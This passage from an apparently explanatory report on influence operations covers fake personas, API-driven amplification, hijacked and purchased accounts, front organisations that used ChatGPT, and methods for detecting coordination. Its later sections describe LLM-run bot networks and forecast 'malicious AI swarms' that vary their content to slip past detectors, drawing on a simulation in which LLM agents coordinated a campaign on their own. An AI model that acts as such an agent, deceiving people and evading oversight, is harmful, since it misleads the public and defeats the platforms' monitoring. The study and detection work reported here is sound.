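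The creators relied heavily on resharing posts by prominent, genuine pro-Palestinian activists, adding their own captions and tagging the activists. Meta thinks they probably hoped the activists would repost them or reply, which would have exposed the personas to real followers. The amplifiers then added likes and comments to create what Meta calls a "manufactured consensus". The activists' opinions were sincere, but the operation misrepresented who was sharing them and how many people agreed.

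According to Meta, the network received negligible engagement from real communities. Yet about 41,000 accounts followed its Instagram accounts, and only about 300 of those could have been the network's own. Meta does not say who the others were. They may have included purchased followers or people who follow back anyone who follows them, so follower counts are weak evidence of an audience.

The operators soon tried to return after the removal. They abandoned elaborate personas for speed and volume, and the new accounts did almost nothing but comment. One group of accounts tried to break into conversations about protests and government crackdowns inside Iran. The other group posed as Americans and was mostly inactive, probably held in reserve. Meta's automated systems caught some of these accounts, and its investigators removed the rest. The removal did not stop the operators, but their new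 accounts were simpler and less likely to win trust.

### Artificial amplification

Operators fake likes, shares and comments because these can influence both readers and the software that ranks posts. The Israeli influence-for-hire network that Meta removed in 2026 connected its accounts to a commercial AI service, which wrote comments to suit each post on the network's main accounts. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

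Researchers have measured amplification most closely on Twitter, which used to label every tweet with the application that sent it. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) uses these labels to study 43 operations that Twitter removed between 2018 and 2021. An API is an interface that lets outside software post, like or follow on a user's behalf.

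In the IRA's data, Pote and colleagues found five applications, such as HelperT and T-Support, that operated through only 12 accounts. The applications posted only retweets, some of real news organisations such as the Guardian and TIME, and others of fake local outlets such as @TodayPittsburgh and @ChicagoILDaily. Activity in four of the applications rose and fell in the same hours, with a correlation of about 0.75 (1 would be a perfect match). The researchers conclude that one entity probably controlled them all. Mixing real and fake outlets may also have made the fake ones look more respectable, although the data can't show whether readers noticed.

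### Automation through third-party applications

The 43 operations had used 3,877 applications. Pote and colleagues removed the least active accounts and kept applications with at least 100 tweets and between 5 and 500 users, which excluded both hobby projects and Twitter's own apps. This left 496 applications, 8,597 accounts and about 21 million tweets. They then looked for groups in three ways:

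- **Similar names.** They divided the length of the opening that two names share by the length of the shorter name. Two IRA tools, "masss post4" and "masss post5", share 10 of 11 characters and so score 0.91. This method grouped 203 applications.
- **Shared accounts.** They divided the number of accounts that used both applications by one more than the number that used the less popular one. If two applications have the same 20 users, they score 20/21, or 0.95. This grouped 106 applications.
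- **Identical habits.** They linked accounts that used the same applications in the same proportions, which produced 91 groups containing 1,747 accounts.

Pote and colleagues examined only the ten largest groups from each method. The largest group by name contained 48 applications called "erased" followed by a number, which 1,453 accounts had used in 12 campaigns. One of them, erased40502, appeared in operations from ten countries, including Turkey, China and Venezuela. They think the applications probably belonged to a posting service that unrelated clients rented, though they can no longer inspect them. However, the names look like labels that Twitter might have substituted when developers deleted their applications, in which case the shared naming pattern is not evidence of common ownership. The use of a single application across so many countries is better evidence of a shared service,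 but that service could have been an ordinary scheduling tool.

Some information operations use commercial tools to post. In a case from Ecuador, Pote and colleagues found 260 accounts that posted through MoreSocial, a social media management tool. The correlation in daily activity exceeded 0.8 for 5,810 of the 33,670 possible pairs of accounts, about one in six. The accounts attacked a mayor, discussed Real Madrid and advertised special offers, which the researchers interpret as an attempt to look organic. IRA accounts and Venezuelan accounts both used another commercial tool, Twibble, to post links automatically, but that doesn't mean they worked together.

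Some of the groups have little to do with politics. One consisted of 33 applications for RoundYearFun web games. When the researchers authorised one from a test account, it followed three cryptocurrency accounts and liked four posts without notifying them.

Pote and colleagues also tested whether the labels help to detect operations, using 26 campaigns for which they had organic accounts to compare. They counted how many kinds of behaviour each pair of accounts shared more often than expected by chance, and scored each account by its highest count with any other account. With five kinds of behaviour, such as sharing the same hashtags or links, the median chance that the method would rank a random operation account above a random organic one was 0.56, barely better than guessing. Adding the application labels raised it to 0.64. Detection improved in every campaign except Cuba's, but the method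 remains weak. Researchers can't repeat the test on current operations because X no longer provides the labels.

### Hashtags and replies

Hashtag hijacking means using an established hashtag for a purpose its original users do not share. Operators may want to bury the original discussion, as the China-linked accounts did with #GenocideGames, or to take part in it under false names, which is harder to recognise. Pote and colleagues found that accounts from a removed Iranian operation had amplified hashtags against compulsory hijab and in favour of overthrowing the regime. They had not expected this and do not explain it. The accounts may have been infiltrating the opposition or building believable personas, or Twitter may have removed some real dissidents by mistake.

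Nimmo and Hutchins note that Spamouflage sometimes used popular hashtags, but its posts typically drew no reaction from outside the operation.

An operation can use replies to reach people who do not follow its accounts, because replies appear beneath posts by someone who already has an audience. Meta removed a network run by Azerbaijanis in Iran and Germany that included 367 Facebook accounts and 360 Instagram accounts. Its Pages had about 4,000 followers and its Instagram accounts had about 34,000. The operators tried to insert their messages into the comments under posts by the BBC and Radio Liberty. Meta does not report how many comments they left or how many people read them.

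Coordinated replies can also be a form of attack, as they were against the basketball executive Daryl Morey. Pote and colleagues cite earlier research by three of them and Tuğrulcan Elmas, which found that operations used coordinated replies both to harass and to support influential people. Critics of a politician can post just as many angry replies without coordinating, so the number of replies alone can't establish an operation.

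### Flooding and deletion

Doppelganger, a Russian operation, became known for copying the websites of European news outlets. When Meta blocked the first copies, the operators created hundreds of new domains. The operation now relies mostly on trying to run large numbers of advertisements on Meta's platforms, each a picture with a few words on it and no link. It does not build an audience. Meta says its systems usually block the advertisements before anyone sees them. The main targets have been Germany, France and Israel. The advertisements stopped in late January 2026 and returned more than a month later, in March, with Hungary as a new target shortly before its election.

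Doppelganger's operators want people to see their claims, so they keep trying until some get through. The #GenocideGames accounts used flooding to hide a subject by keeping people from seeing anything useful about it. Large amounts of junk content can also serve neither purpose, as turned out to be the case with the Chinese-language spam on X.

Deleting posts can help operators post more. *Manipulating Twitter through Deletions* (Torres-Lugo et al., 2022) examined more than a billion deletions by over 11 million accounts. Some accounts got around Twitter's daily limit by deleting tweets, and posted more than 26,000 in a day. Coordinated groups also repeatedly liked and unliked posts that were later deleted, which can distort how Twitter ranks posts. The study covered Twitter as a whole, so these accounts did not necessarily belong to information operations. Its results show that researchers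 who collect only the remaining tweets will underestimate what such accounts did.

Operators also use deletion to limit the damage from exposure. Russian military intelligence submitted articles to news websites under the name of an invented journalist, "Alice Donovan". After reporters exposed her, the operators removed her name from websites they controlled but left the articles up. They also claimed she had deleted social media accounts that the platforms had in fact removed.

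### Impersonation

Some operations impersonate real people or organizations to borrow their reputations, rather than inventing new identities. Meta attributes one such network to Ruposters, a Moscow news aggregator that has worked on government-related contracts. Its operators impersonated diplomatic bodies such as the United Nations, created local media outlets and targeted about 20 countries. Meta removed 52 Facebook accounts, 134 Pages and 35 Instagram accounts. About 238,000 accounts followed the Pages.

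Another Russian network, aimed at Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, shared opinion articles published under false bylines on legitimate news websites. Some bylines named real people who had not written the articles, and others named people who did not exist. Because the websites were genuine, checking them would not have revealed the deception.

Operators also impersonate software. Pote and colleagues found 21 applications in Saudi Arabia's operation with names such as "Twitter for I phone 0", which resembles the label on tweets from an ordinary phone. Another application imitated the name of the app Tweetbot for iOS but replaced the letter O with a Greek capital omicron, which readers could not tell apart. These names were probably meant to make automated posts look as if people had typed them.

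### Front organisations and invented journalists

Some operations invent an institution to give their claims authority. In 2026 OpenAI reported on three operations that invented institutions or journalists. Its August report covers the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel whose website consisted largely of copied articles. Its October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, covers a Russian operation it calls "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it calls "Bogus Bylines".

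| | International Burke Institute | Social Research Center ("Dark Clark") | Iranian "journalists" ("Bogus Bylines") |
|---|---|---|---|
| What operators faked | Experts' membership, authorship of articles, and analysts on Instagram | The person in charge, leaked documents and an official email address | Seven journalists |
| What AI produced | Promotional posts, replies to strangers, logos, and photos and videos of the analysts | Internal reports, translations, forged leaks and scripts for recordings | Edited articles, pitches to editors, internal reports and comments |
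| What people did | Copied articles; a few people in Israel may have represented the institute | Local staff did genuine research without knowing who employed them | Editors accepted the articles |

The Burke Institute claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, an article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the list also included at least three of the think tank's own current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

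The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the institute's articles and to reply to real writers on the newsletter platform Substack, usually asking them to follow the institute. OpenAI says its models did not write the articles or the country reports. Meta, which found the network after OpenAI shared information, saw more use of AI in its part of the operation. Invented analysts and former officials appeared on Instagram with matching photographs and videos of them speaking to the camera. The operators also uploaded papers by fictitious authors to genuine sites that host academic research.

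The Social Research Center presented itself as a platform for research on Indians living in Latin America. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), its local employees apparently worked in good faith and produced much of what it published. Russian operators controlled it through an invented woman named "Mia Clark", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The same operators claimed that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address that appeared to belong to a regional education office. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, adds that they tricked schools into holding events that could serve as anti-Ukrainian propaganda.

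NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the people running this operation mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their work for unspecified superiors. People who write such reports have a reason to exaggerate, so their claims of success need checking. OpenAI did find that some of the forged material had circulated widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

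The Iranian operators offered articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran to real publications. OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles, published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators also generated batches of comments in English and Persian, which drew little attention. The articles had credibility that the comments lacked because an editor had chosen them.

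None of these tactics required generative AI. In 2020 people associated with the IRA ran PeaceData, a news website with invented editors whose faces came from image-generating software. They used job sites to hire real freelance writers, who didn't know whom they were working for, and paid them through PayPal. OpenAI wrote that the 2026 operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

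### Tactics that campaigners also use

Parties, charities and unions use many of the same methods openly.

| Method | Ordinary campaigning | Reported deceptive use |
|---|---|---|
| Message discipline | A party gives its candidates the same lines | A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria posted identical text from different fake accounts in quick succession |
| Hashtag drives | A union asks its members to post on one day | Operators give the impression that unconnected people chose the same hashtag |
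| Tagging influencers | A charity tags a well-known supporter | Iranian personas tagged activists who could not know who was approaching them |
| Publishing polls | A campaign releases a favourable poll under its own name | A Russian network invented a research institute, asked leading questions and advertised the answers as statistics |
| Sharing favourable news | A press office circulates a good article | The same Russian network promoted real Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin envoy while planting others on websites that publish for a fee |

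In each case, the deceptive version hides a fact the audience would use to judge the message, such as who paid for a poll.

The kill chain does not distinguish information operations from organic discourse. Nimmo and Hutchins's examples of coordination include left-wing activists who used publicly viewable spreadsheets to organise supporters' posts during a 2017 election in Alabama. They warn that the model is not designed to analyse organic social movements, and they define an operation partly by its apparent intent to cause harm. Many unions also coordinate and target their engagement, so they would match those stages of the model. Evasion is ambiguous too, because people who live under censorship also disguise words to get past filters. Disguised identity is a better sign, but analysts still have to allow for the anonymity that political speech has always needed.

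Five Venezuelan applications in Pote and colleagues' data show how hard it can be to tell real supporters from invented ones. The applications had political names, including one named after the ruling party, the PSUV, and over 80 per cent of the posts they sent were retweets. Supporters may have knowingly let the party post through their accounts, which would be openly partisan automation, or operators may have controlled the accounts and invented the supporters. The names are consistent with either explanation, so investigators need evidence about who ran the accounts.

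### What AI has changed

By 2026, generative AI had become a normal part of information operations. Meta found it in every network in its August 2026 report, with uses ranging from a single profile picture to automated production of text, images and video. A year earlier, it had been an occasional tactic of the operators with the most resources.

Personas have improved most visibly. Operators used to generate one face for an account, but they can now give the same invented person several photographs, a biography, research articles and videos. The network behind "Ani", the supposed Armenian in Berlin, produced videos that matched its personas' profile photographs, which Meta says would once have taken a great deal of manual work. State-linked and commercial networks now both commonly use AI-generated video. In most of the cases Meta reviewed, forensic analysis could still identify the video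 as AI-generated, but ordinary viewers do not have that analysis.

AI has also removed some of the language mistakes that used to expose foreign operators. The people behind the Burke Institute wrote prompts in Russian, asked ChatGPT for posts in English and told it to hide any clue that they were Russian. An article about Germany on their website, produced without that help, mentioned "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call the three-party coalition the "traffic light" coalition, and "svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, so the phrase had probably been machine-translated.

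The change in volume comes from connecting models to other software. The Israeli network's automated comments each needed little human work. Meta expects scale and speed of adaptation to matter more than content quality in the next phase. It had not yet seen operators extensively use AI agents, which can plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves.

Operators also combine models from several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning, probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently intended for another company's video generator. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* reports that accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement continued related work with other tools after OpenAI's models refused some requests. Each company therefore sees only part of an operation, and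 an article that OpenAI says its models did not write may still have come from another company's model.

The way operators distribute content has changed less than the way they produce it. They still need accounts that people follow, editors who accept articles or real users who pass posts on. Digital Watch's summary of OpenAI's findings on Rybar, a Russian network that used ChatGPT to draft and translate posts, attributes the campaign's impact more to the reach and coordination of its accounts than to its use of AI. Operators also still join disputes that are already under way. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese operators who exploited Americans' existing worries about energy prices and data centres, but OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity.

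Meta says detection still works because it depends on behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, which operators can't entirely hide by writing better posts. It says such signals identified the networks in its August report, although its investigators found the Burke Institute network after OpenAI shared information with them. But Meta can report only the networks it caught, so its record would look the same if AI had helped some operators vary their behaviour enough to escape detection.

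## Accounts and platforms

Operators can get the accounts that every tactic needs by writing software, paying staff to invent people, stealing accounts, buying them ready-made, or hiring people who already have their own. Each method leaves part of the account genuine, and the evidence investigators should look for depends on which part is false.

| Type of account | What is genuine | What is false | Trace it tends to leave |
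|---|---|---|---|
| Automated | Sometimes the owner | That a person is typing | Repeated sequences of actions, or posting software |
| Persona run by staff | A person writes the posts | Who that person is, and that the personas are different people | Shared devices, reused photographs and biographies |
| Hijacked | The owner, the history and the followers | Who wrote the latest posts | A login from a new place, an abrupt change of subject |
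| Bought or aged | The creation date | The life the account seems to have had | Registration in bursts, then silence, then a new purpose |
| Hired local person | The operator's name and location | Who is paying, and often the brand | The same material from people who seem unconnected |

A single operation often mixes these types. Software can run a hijacked account, and a freelancer may switch to fake accounts after a platform removes their real one. Any type of account in the table can act as a creator or an amplifier, the two roles in the Iranian network.

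### Software and paid staff

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners* (2024), the Russian broadcaster RT developed a bot farm that Russia's Federal Security Service operated. Investigators searched 968 X accounts. The operators had used AI to create the profiles, many of them supposedly belonging to Americans, and promoted messages that supported the Russian government's aims. X suspended the remaining accounts.

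Accounts run by software tend to have different habits from accounts run by people. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues, 2026) represents each account's activity as a string of symbols, such as T for a post, r for a retweet and a dot for a long pause. It divides the string into segments and measures how much each segment differs from the ones before it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Human accounts mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.3, so people vary their habits within limits. Some bots hardly changed at all, while others changed drastically, possibly because someone had given them a new purpose.

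Repetitive activity is evidence that an account is automated, but not that it is deceptive. The Fox News account also showed repetitive patterns, and it belongs to the organisation it names. @TEN_GOP, which the Internet Research Agency used to pose as Tennessee Republicans, showed a different pattern, switching suddenly between ordinary-looking activity and repetitive bursts.

Paid staff are harder to spot this way because they have human habits. In operations that Twitter attributed to Venezuela and Uganda, the accounts' actions changed over time in much the same way as those of ordinary accounts discussing similar subjects.

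Staff cannot easily hide that one operator runs several personas. In 2025 Meta acted against 55 Facebook accounts, 36 Pages and 23 Groups in the Polish network that favoured the Law and Justice party, and found direct links to an individual in Poland. The personas included left-wingers, right-wingers and history enthusiasts, and each posted in civic groups that matched its stated politics. A member of a left-wing group might have found nothing odd about the left-wing persona, because the deception lay in its connection to the right-wing one. The operators also promoted their own genuine profiles, which linked the fake personas to a real person. Iranian operators made a similar mistake when they reused personas in campaigns years apart.

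### Hijacked accounts

Between April and May 2026, hundreds of Bluesky accounts began posting pro-Kremlin videos and fake news reports without their owners' knowledge. Researchers at Clemson University linked the posts to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, and to an operation known as Matryoshka, which fakes reports by real news organisations. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes some of the victims, including Ben Gilbert, an economist at the Colorado School of Mines who rarely posted, and then mostly about natural resources. His account carried a video blaming a shortage of police in France on French support for Ukraine. He learned of it when the newspaper contacted him.

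It is unclear how many accounts the operators hijacked. Clemson's Darren Linvill had tracked at least a couple of hundred and thought the real number was far higher, according to Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026). Bluesky removed as many as a couple of thousand posts. It also said it had removed 4,907 accounts linked to state-backed activity so far that year, but that figure covers all such operations and is not a count of hijackings.

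Press coverage concentrated on journalists, professors and filmmakers, which makes the operation look carefully targeted. Bluesky said that most of the accounts were older and dormant, although some were active. Both descriptions may be right. Bluesky said its own systems had not been breached, and the operators probably got in with passwords leaked in breaches elsewhere. They may therefore have taken whatever accounts they could open and then taken advantage of the well-known ones.

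A hijacked account has a real history, real followers and sometimes a respected name, so the usual advice to check the profile fails. The best outward sign of a hijacking is a change in what the account posts about. This sign is weaker for dormant accounts, because people sometimes return after years away with new interests. In one case on Bluesky, posts from hijacked accounts drew little attention, averaging 50 views before the platform took them down.

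Removing a hijacked account is also more awkward than removing a fake one, because its owner is a victim. Bluesky suspended many of the accounts until their owners came forward to reset them. Pamela Wood, a political reporter at The Baltimore Banner, was on holiday when Bluesky suspended her account over a post about an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. She said Bluesky told her little except that someone might have got into the account.

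Matryoshka had earlier impersonated people without stealing their passwords. According to heise's *Russian disinformation campaigns discover Bluesky*, it copied real people's profiles and posts from X to new Bluesky accounts and inserted false posts among the copied ones. Anyone can trace such a copy to the original, but only by looking on another platform.

### Free replacements and accounts for sale

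In June 2020 Twitter removed 7,340 accounts that it attributed to Turkey's ruling party, the AKP, and released nearly 37 million of their tweets. Some of the accounts were stolen, including, according to Twitter, those of organisations critical of President Erdoğan. Taking over these accounts silenced critics and gave the operators more accounts to use. The rest of the network used free accounts, which anyone can open.

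Merhi, Rajtmajer and Lee (2021), in *Information Operations in Turkey*, looked for accounts that had replaced the ones Twitter removed. They picked 13 live accounts that closely resembled the removed ones and had often interacted with them, then collected every account that followed those 13 or that those 13 followed. They excluded Erdoğan and the accounts he followed, and kept only accounts created since the start of 2020. This left 7,973 suspect accounts, more than Twitter had removed, and 169 of them looked like direct replacements for particular removed accounts.

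The operators seem to have prepared to lose accounts. Many accounts named a retweeting or "favouriting" group in their profiles, so a member who lost an account could find the others again. They also posted about 1.1 million "follow trains", tweets that list accounts and ask readers to follow them all. Only 1,426 of the removed accounts were still active in 2020, and nearly all of those last posted that January. During that month they interacted with the new accounts 530 times, and all but three of those interactions were retweets or follow trains, as one would expect if the old accounts were passing on their audience.

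Some of the 7,973 were almost certainly sincere AKP supporters, who would also follow those accounts and join such groups. Twitter had suspended 2,454 of them, about 31 per cent, by December 2021. That supports the suspicion, but Twitter also suspends accounts for spam and abuse unconnected to any party. Merhi and colleagues trained a language model on the removed accounts' tweets, and it identified 79 per cent of the suspended accounts, but more than a third of the accounts it flagged in the same test belonged to ordinary users.

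Operators can buy accounts instead of creating their own. A new account with no followers attracts suspicion, so sellers let accounts age before anyone uses them. In 2026 Meta disabled more than 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts that had been mass-produced, predominantly in Pakistan. Meta believes the makers used scripts to create them in bursts and stockpiled them for scammers. The makers and the intended users were probably different people, though Meta could not rule out a single operator doing both.

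Dormant accounts are difficult to find because classifiers that look for suspicious posts or friendships have none to work with. One set of dormant accounts was identifiable by its names, which software had generated in Hindi without regard to how the language works. Some names were one consonant repeated several times, which nobody could pronounce. The accounts' registration data also differed from that of ordinary sign-ups.

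Meta removed this stock under its fraud rules and has not reported that any of it was used in an information operation. But the same trade also supplies operations. In the network run by freelancers in France and Spain, probably for Russians, some of the fake profiles that managed Pages and placed advertisements appear to have come from account farms. Shared suppliers complicate investigations, because two networks whose accounts came from the same batch may have nothing else in common.

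*Attentional DoS*, a 2026 paper on repeated reposting, cites a study in which Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer identified retweet bots by buying their services on a black market. This method gives near-certain labels, whereas most studies have to infer which accounts are for hire. Ariyarathne and colleagues cite related work by Elmas on accounts that abruptly changed their identity and purpose. Such a change is the main sign of a bought account once its new owner begins to use it. Hijacked accounts show a similar change, but when an account has been sold, nobody comes forward to complain.

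### Local people hired to post

The African freelancers whom Meta reported in December 2025 mostly used their own accounts and worked in or near the countries they addressed. Some advertised on freelance sites such as Upwork. But the local news brands they ran were fake and gave the false impression that nobody in Russia was behind them.

| | Freelancers in several countries | Freelancer in Cameroon |
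|---|---|---|
| Likely client | Individuals in Russia | Employees of RT |
| Facebook accounts removed | 67 | 10 |
| Pages removed | 70 | 2 |
| Instagram accounts removed | None reported | 9 |
| Accounts following the Pages | About 621,400 | About 20,800 |
| Advertising | About $107,300 | None reported |
| Did the operators know the sponsor? | Meta has no evidence that most did | Possibly |

In the larger network, some of the same political messages appeared as paid advertisements on established local media Pages, which sell space to anyone who messages them. The Cameroon network created two apparently independent outlets, Allô Afrique and Derniere Minute, which sometimes shared RT-branded material and ran videos featuring RT employees without disclosing their employer. The presence of RT employees is much stronger evidence of a link to RT than similar slogans are, because an independent outlet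 might well agree with Russia but would be unlikely to have RT's staff in its videos.

Hiring locals lets a sponsor skip acquiring and disguising fake accounts, the stages at which platforms are best at catching them. Account removals also do less harm to the sponsor. Meta saw sponsors quickly replace freelancers whose accounts it had removed. The freelancers, however, may lose the accounts they use for legitimate work.

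Some operations feature real people in their content. In Moldova, a network linked to individuals associated with the Gagauz Executive Committee, the government of an autonomous region, published original video interviews with local residents under the name "Voice of Gagauzia". The brand appeared to be a grassroots initiative but was covertly promoting campaign messages.

### Accounts run by language models

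Operators can use a language model to avoid repeated text, one of the oldest signs of automation. An early example was fox8, a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT to promote cryptocurrency scams and other harmful content. Researchers at Indiana University described it in 2023, after noticing that some accounts had mistakenly posted refusals from ChatGPT that contained phrases such as "as an AI language model". Operators can easily filter out such refusals.

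Ariyarathne and colleagues have since compared the fox8 bots with human accounts. The bots' sequences of posts, replies and retweets varied about as much as people's did, but the kinds of content they posted varied more. Although an individual account could look normal, the group was easier to recognise because many of its members followed one another and repeatedly amplified each other's posts.

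Even accounts in the same group no longer need to copy each other's messages. *TeleTwin* (2026) points out that each message in a campaign can be a separate paraphrase, or a translation into another language, at no extra cost. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes how operators might use this ability to build "malicious AI swarms", sets of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt to reactions, and need little human oversight. Detectors of coordination mostly look for accounts that are too similar to be independent, so a swarm with varied faces, slang and posting times might escape them.

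That is a forecast. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence as of October 2026 that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. They separate four levels of AI use:

- **AI-assisted content production:** people use models to write, translate or vary messages.
- **Coordinated synthetic personas:** many accounts have distinct identities, but people still direct most of what they do.
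- **Adaptive multi-agent campaigns:** agents change their messages or targets in response to engagement, with less supervision.
- **Goal-revising swarms:** agents also change their intermediate aims and redistribute the work among themselves.

The documented cases seem to belong to the lower two levels. Meta did not report that the Israeli network's comment bots chose their own targets or changed their methods. According to the 2026 paper, operations that combine people and AI will probably come before fully autonomous ones, because people supply local knowledge, working accounts and credibility.

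Evidence that agents can organise themselves comes from simulation. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, built an artificial social network of 50 agents, all run by language models. Ten had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 stood in for ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign, with profiles based on real Twitter users from the 2020 US election. The researchers ran each of three conditions three times.

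| | Shared goal only | Told who their teammates are | Regular discussion and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign agents' reshares that went to teammates | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts (1 = same meaning) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Similarity of ordinary agents' posts | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.61 |

The agents were not told how to coordinate, but when they knew who was on their side, they coordinated about as closely as when they voted on strategy. Their posts were much more alike than the ordinary agents' posts, and became slightly more so as they cooperated more closely. Part of the similarity comes from the task, since ten accounts that promote one candidate will write about the same thing. An operator could also instruct agents to vary their wording, but the experiment did not test this. The simulated users' adoption of the hashtag is weak evidence of how real people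 would respond.

The text of posts may still help identify AI-powered bots. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) describes models that imitated real users' writing styles and opinions to produce training examples. Classifiers trained on these examples became substantially better at identifying real AI-powered bots. This could help detect accounts like fox8's, but it would also flag honest people who use a chatbot to polish their posts, because it detects the use of AI rather than deception.

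### What X's location display revealed

In November 2025 X added a panel to profiles that shows the country or region where the company believes the account is based. Users soon found that several popular accounts with patriotic American names appeared to be abroad. MAGA Nation, which had more than 390,000 followers, appeared to be in Eastern Europe, and others in Nigeria, Bangladesh and Thailand.

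Many of these accounts may simply be trying to make money, although many people took their country labels as proof of foreign interference. X pays subscribers according to the engagement they attract, and American politics attracts a lot. Payments that would be small in the United States can be a good income in Bangladesh. The foreign spammers whom Facebook described in 2020 had the same motive, though they earned their money from advertisements on their own websites. Such accounts deceive readers about who is speaking, so they may break X's rule on fake personas. They are information operations only if someone is coordinating them for a strategic goal, which a country label can't show.

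The labels were also sometimes wrong. X withdrew a field showing where each account was created because the data were unreliable for older accounts. Travel and virtual private networks, which route a connection through another country, can also make the displayed location wrong. The panel placed Motasem Dalloul, a Palestinian journalist in Gaza, in Poland, and Israel's foreign ministry cited this as evidence that his reporting was fake. He replied with a video of himself in Gaza.

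The display would also miss some operations. The freelancer who probably worked for RT would have appeared, correctly, to be in Cameroon. A foreign label on an account that claims to be American is a good reason to ask who runs it, but a matching label is only weak evidence that the account is genuine.

### One operation, several platforms

Operators spread their work across services partly because each suits a different task. In one network that Meta linked to the Social Design Agency, websites hosted the articles, and 10 Facebook accounts, 7 Pages and 4 Instagram accounts promoted them. The network's advertisements sent readers through an intermediate address that could redirect them. The sites also used geofencing, which shows different content depending on the visitor's location, so someone who checks a link from a country the operators aren't targeting may see something harmless.

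Other operations copy posts between platforms automatically. CheckFirst's *Roska bridge* (2026) describes a Russian operation that has run since at least September 2025. Its accounts flood Mastodon, a social platform made up of independently run servers, with material from pro-Russian Telegram channels and a network of Russian websites. Brid.gy, an open-source tool, then copies the posts to Bluesky. Bluesky's moderators can see the copies but have no control over the Mastodon accounts that posted the originals.

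In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024) linked accounts that shared unusually similar sets of web addresses, both within and between platforms. They used posts about the US election from May and June 2024, including about 6 million posts from X, 4.3 million messages from Telegram and 46,310 posts from Facebook.

Most connections between platforms joined X accounts to Telegram channels. The accounts in this cluster promoted mainly right-wing American sites, above all The Gateway Pundit, with 23,513 shares, but also Russian state-affiliated media. Coordinated channels made up about 1 per cent of the Telegram channels in the data but posted nearly half of the links to those outlets. None of the channels declared a connection to a media organisation.

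The Facebook accounts were largely separate from the rest. This may reflect how people used Facebook, or it may result from gaps in the data. The researchers could collect only public posts by Pages and groups, through a Meta tool that has since shut down, so any personal accounts that carried links from Telegram to Facebook would not have appeared.

The study shows that accounts on different platforms promoted the same sites, but not that they were part of one operation with a division of labour. Enthusiasts who read the same Telegram channels would also share the same links. A separate comparison of the wording of posts identified 16 coordinated Facebook accounts, all belonging to The Young Turks, a left-leaning media network that was presumably posting its own programmes. The study uses the term "coordinated inauthentic activity", but its method shows only that accounts post similar content,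 not that their identities are false.

The study didn't cover TikTok or Reddit, which other operations have used. Allô Afrique and its sister outlet were on TikTok, X and Telegram as well as Meta's platforms, and the network that promoted the "Strong Armenia" party was also on TikTok and YouTube. In 2019 Reddit banned 61 accounts that it linked to a suspected Russian operation, after leaked documents on UK-US trade talks appeared on the site.

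| Service | Work that operators have done there | What its owner can't see alone |
|---|---|---|
| The operators' websites | Publish articles under invented news brands | The fake accounts that send readers |
| Telegram | Supply material for others to repost | Who reposts it elsewhere, and under what name |
| X | Share links and join political arguments | Where the links came from |
| Facebook | Run Pages and advertisements | Instructions sent through other channels, and what readers find after a redirect |
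| TikTok | Publish videos for a brand that also exists elsewhere | Who runs the brand's other accounts |
| Reddit | Post documents for others to find | How the documents reached the person who posted them |

Each company can therefore remove only its own part of a network. Companies can fill some of the gaps by sharing information. Meta's investigation of the larger African network drew on work by VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference. But no exchange between platforms would have revealed a freelancer's instructions if they came by telephone or in a private chat. Meta could only infer them from the matching advertisements.

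## Measuring coordination between accounts

Platforms can link accounts through phone numbers, servers and other records that outsiders never see, so outside researchers mostly have to work from what accounts posted and when. They look for accounts that do the same things more often than would be expected by chance, and treat this behavioural similarity as evidence of a common plan. They usually measure it with a similarity network, in which each point is an account and stronger links connect accounts that behave more alike.

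Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the general form of the method. It needs no examples of known operations to learn from. In its commonest version, researchers take these steps:

1. **Choose a trace.** A trace is any recorded behaviour that accounts might have in common, such as shared links, hashtags, reposts, near-identical text or posting times. The choice depends on a guess about how the operators work.
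2. **Drop accounts with little activity**, because two or three posts are too few to compare.
3. **Describe each account by its traces**, listing each item and how often the account used it.
4. **Give rare items more weight.**
5. **Compute the similarity of each pair of accounts.**
6. **Keep the strong links** and discard the rest.
7. **Find clusters** of linked accounts, then read their posts.

### The formulas and a worked example

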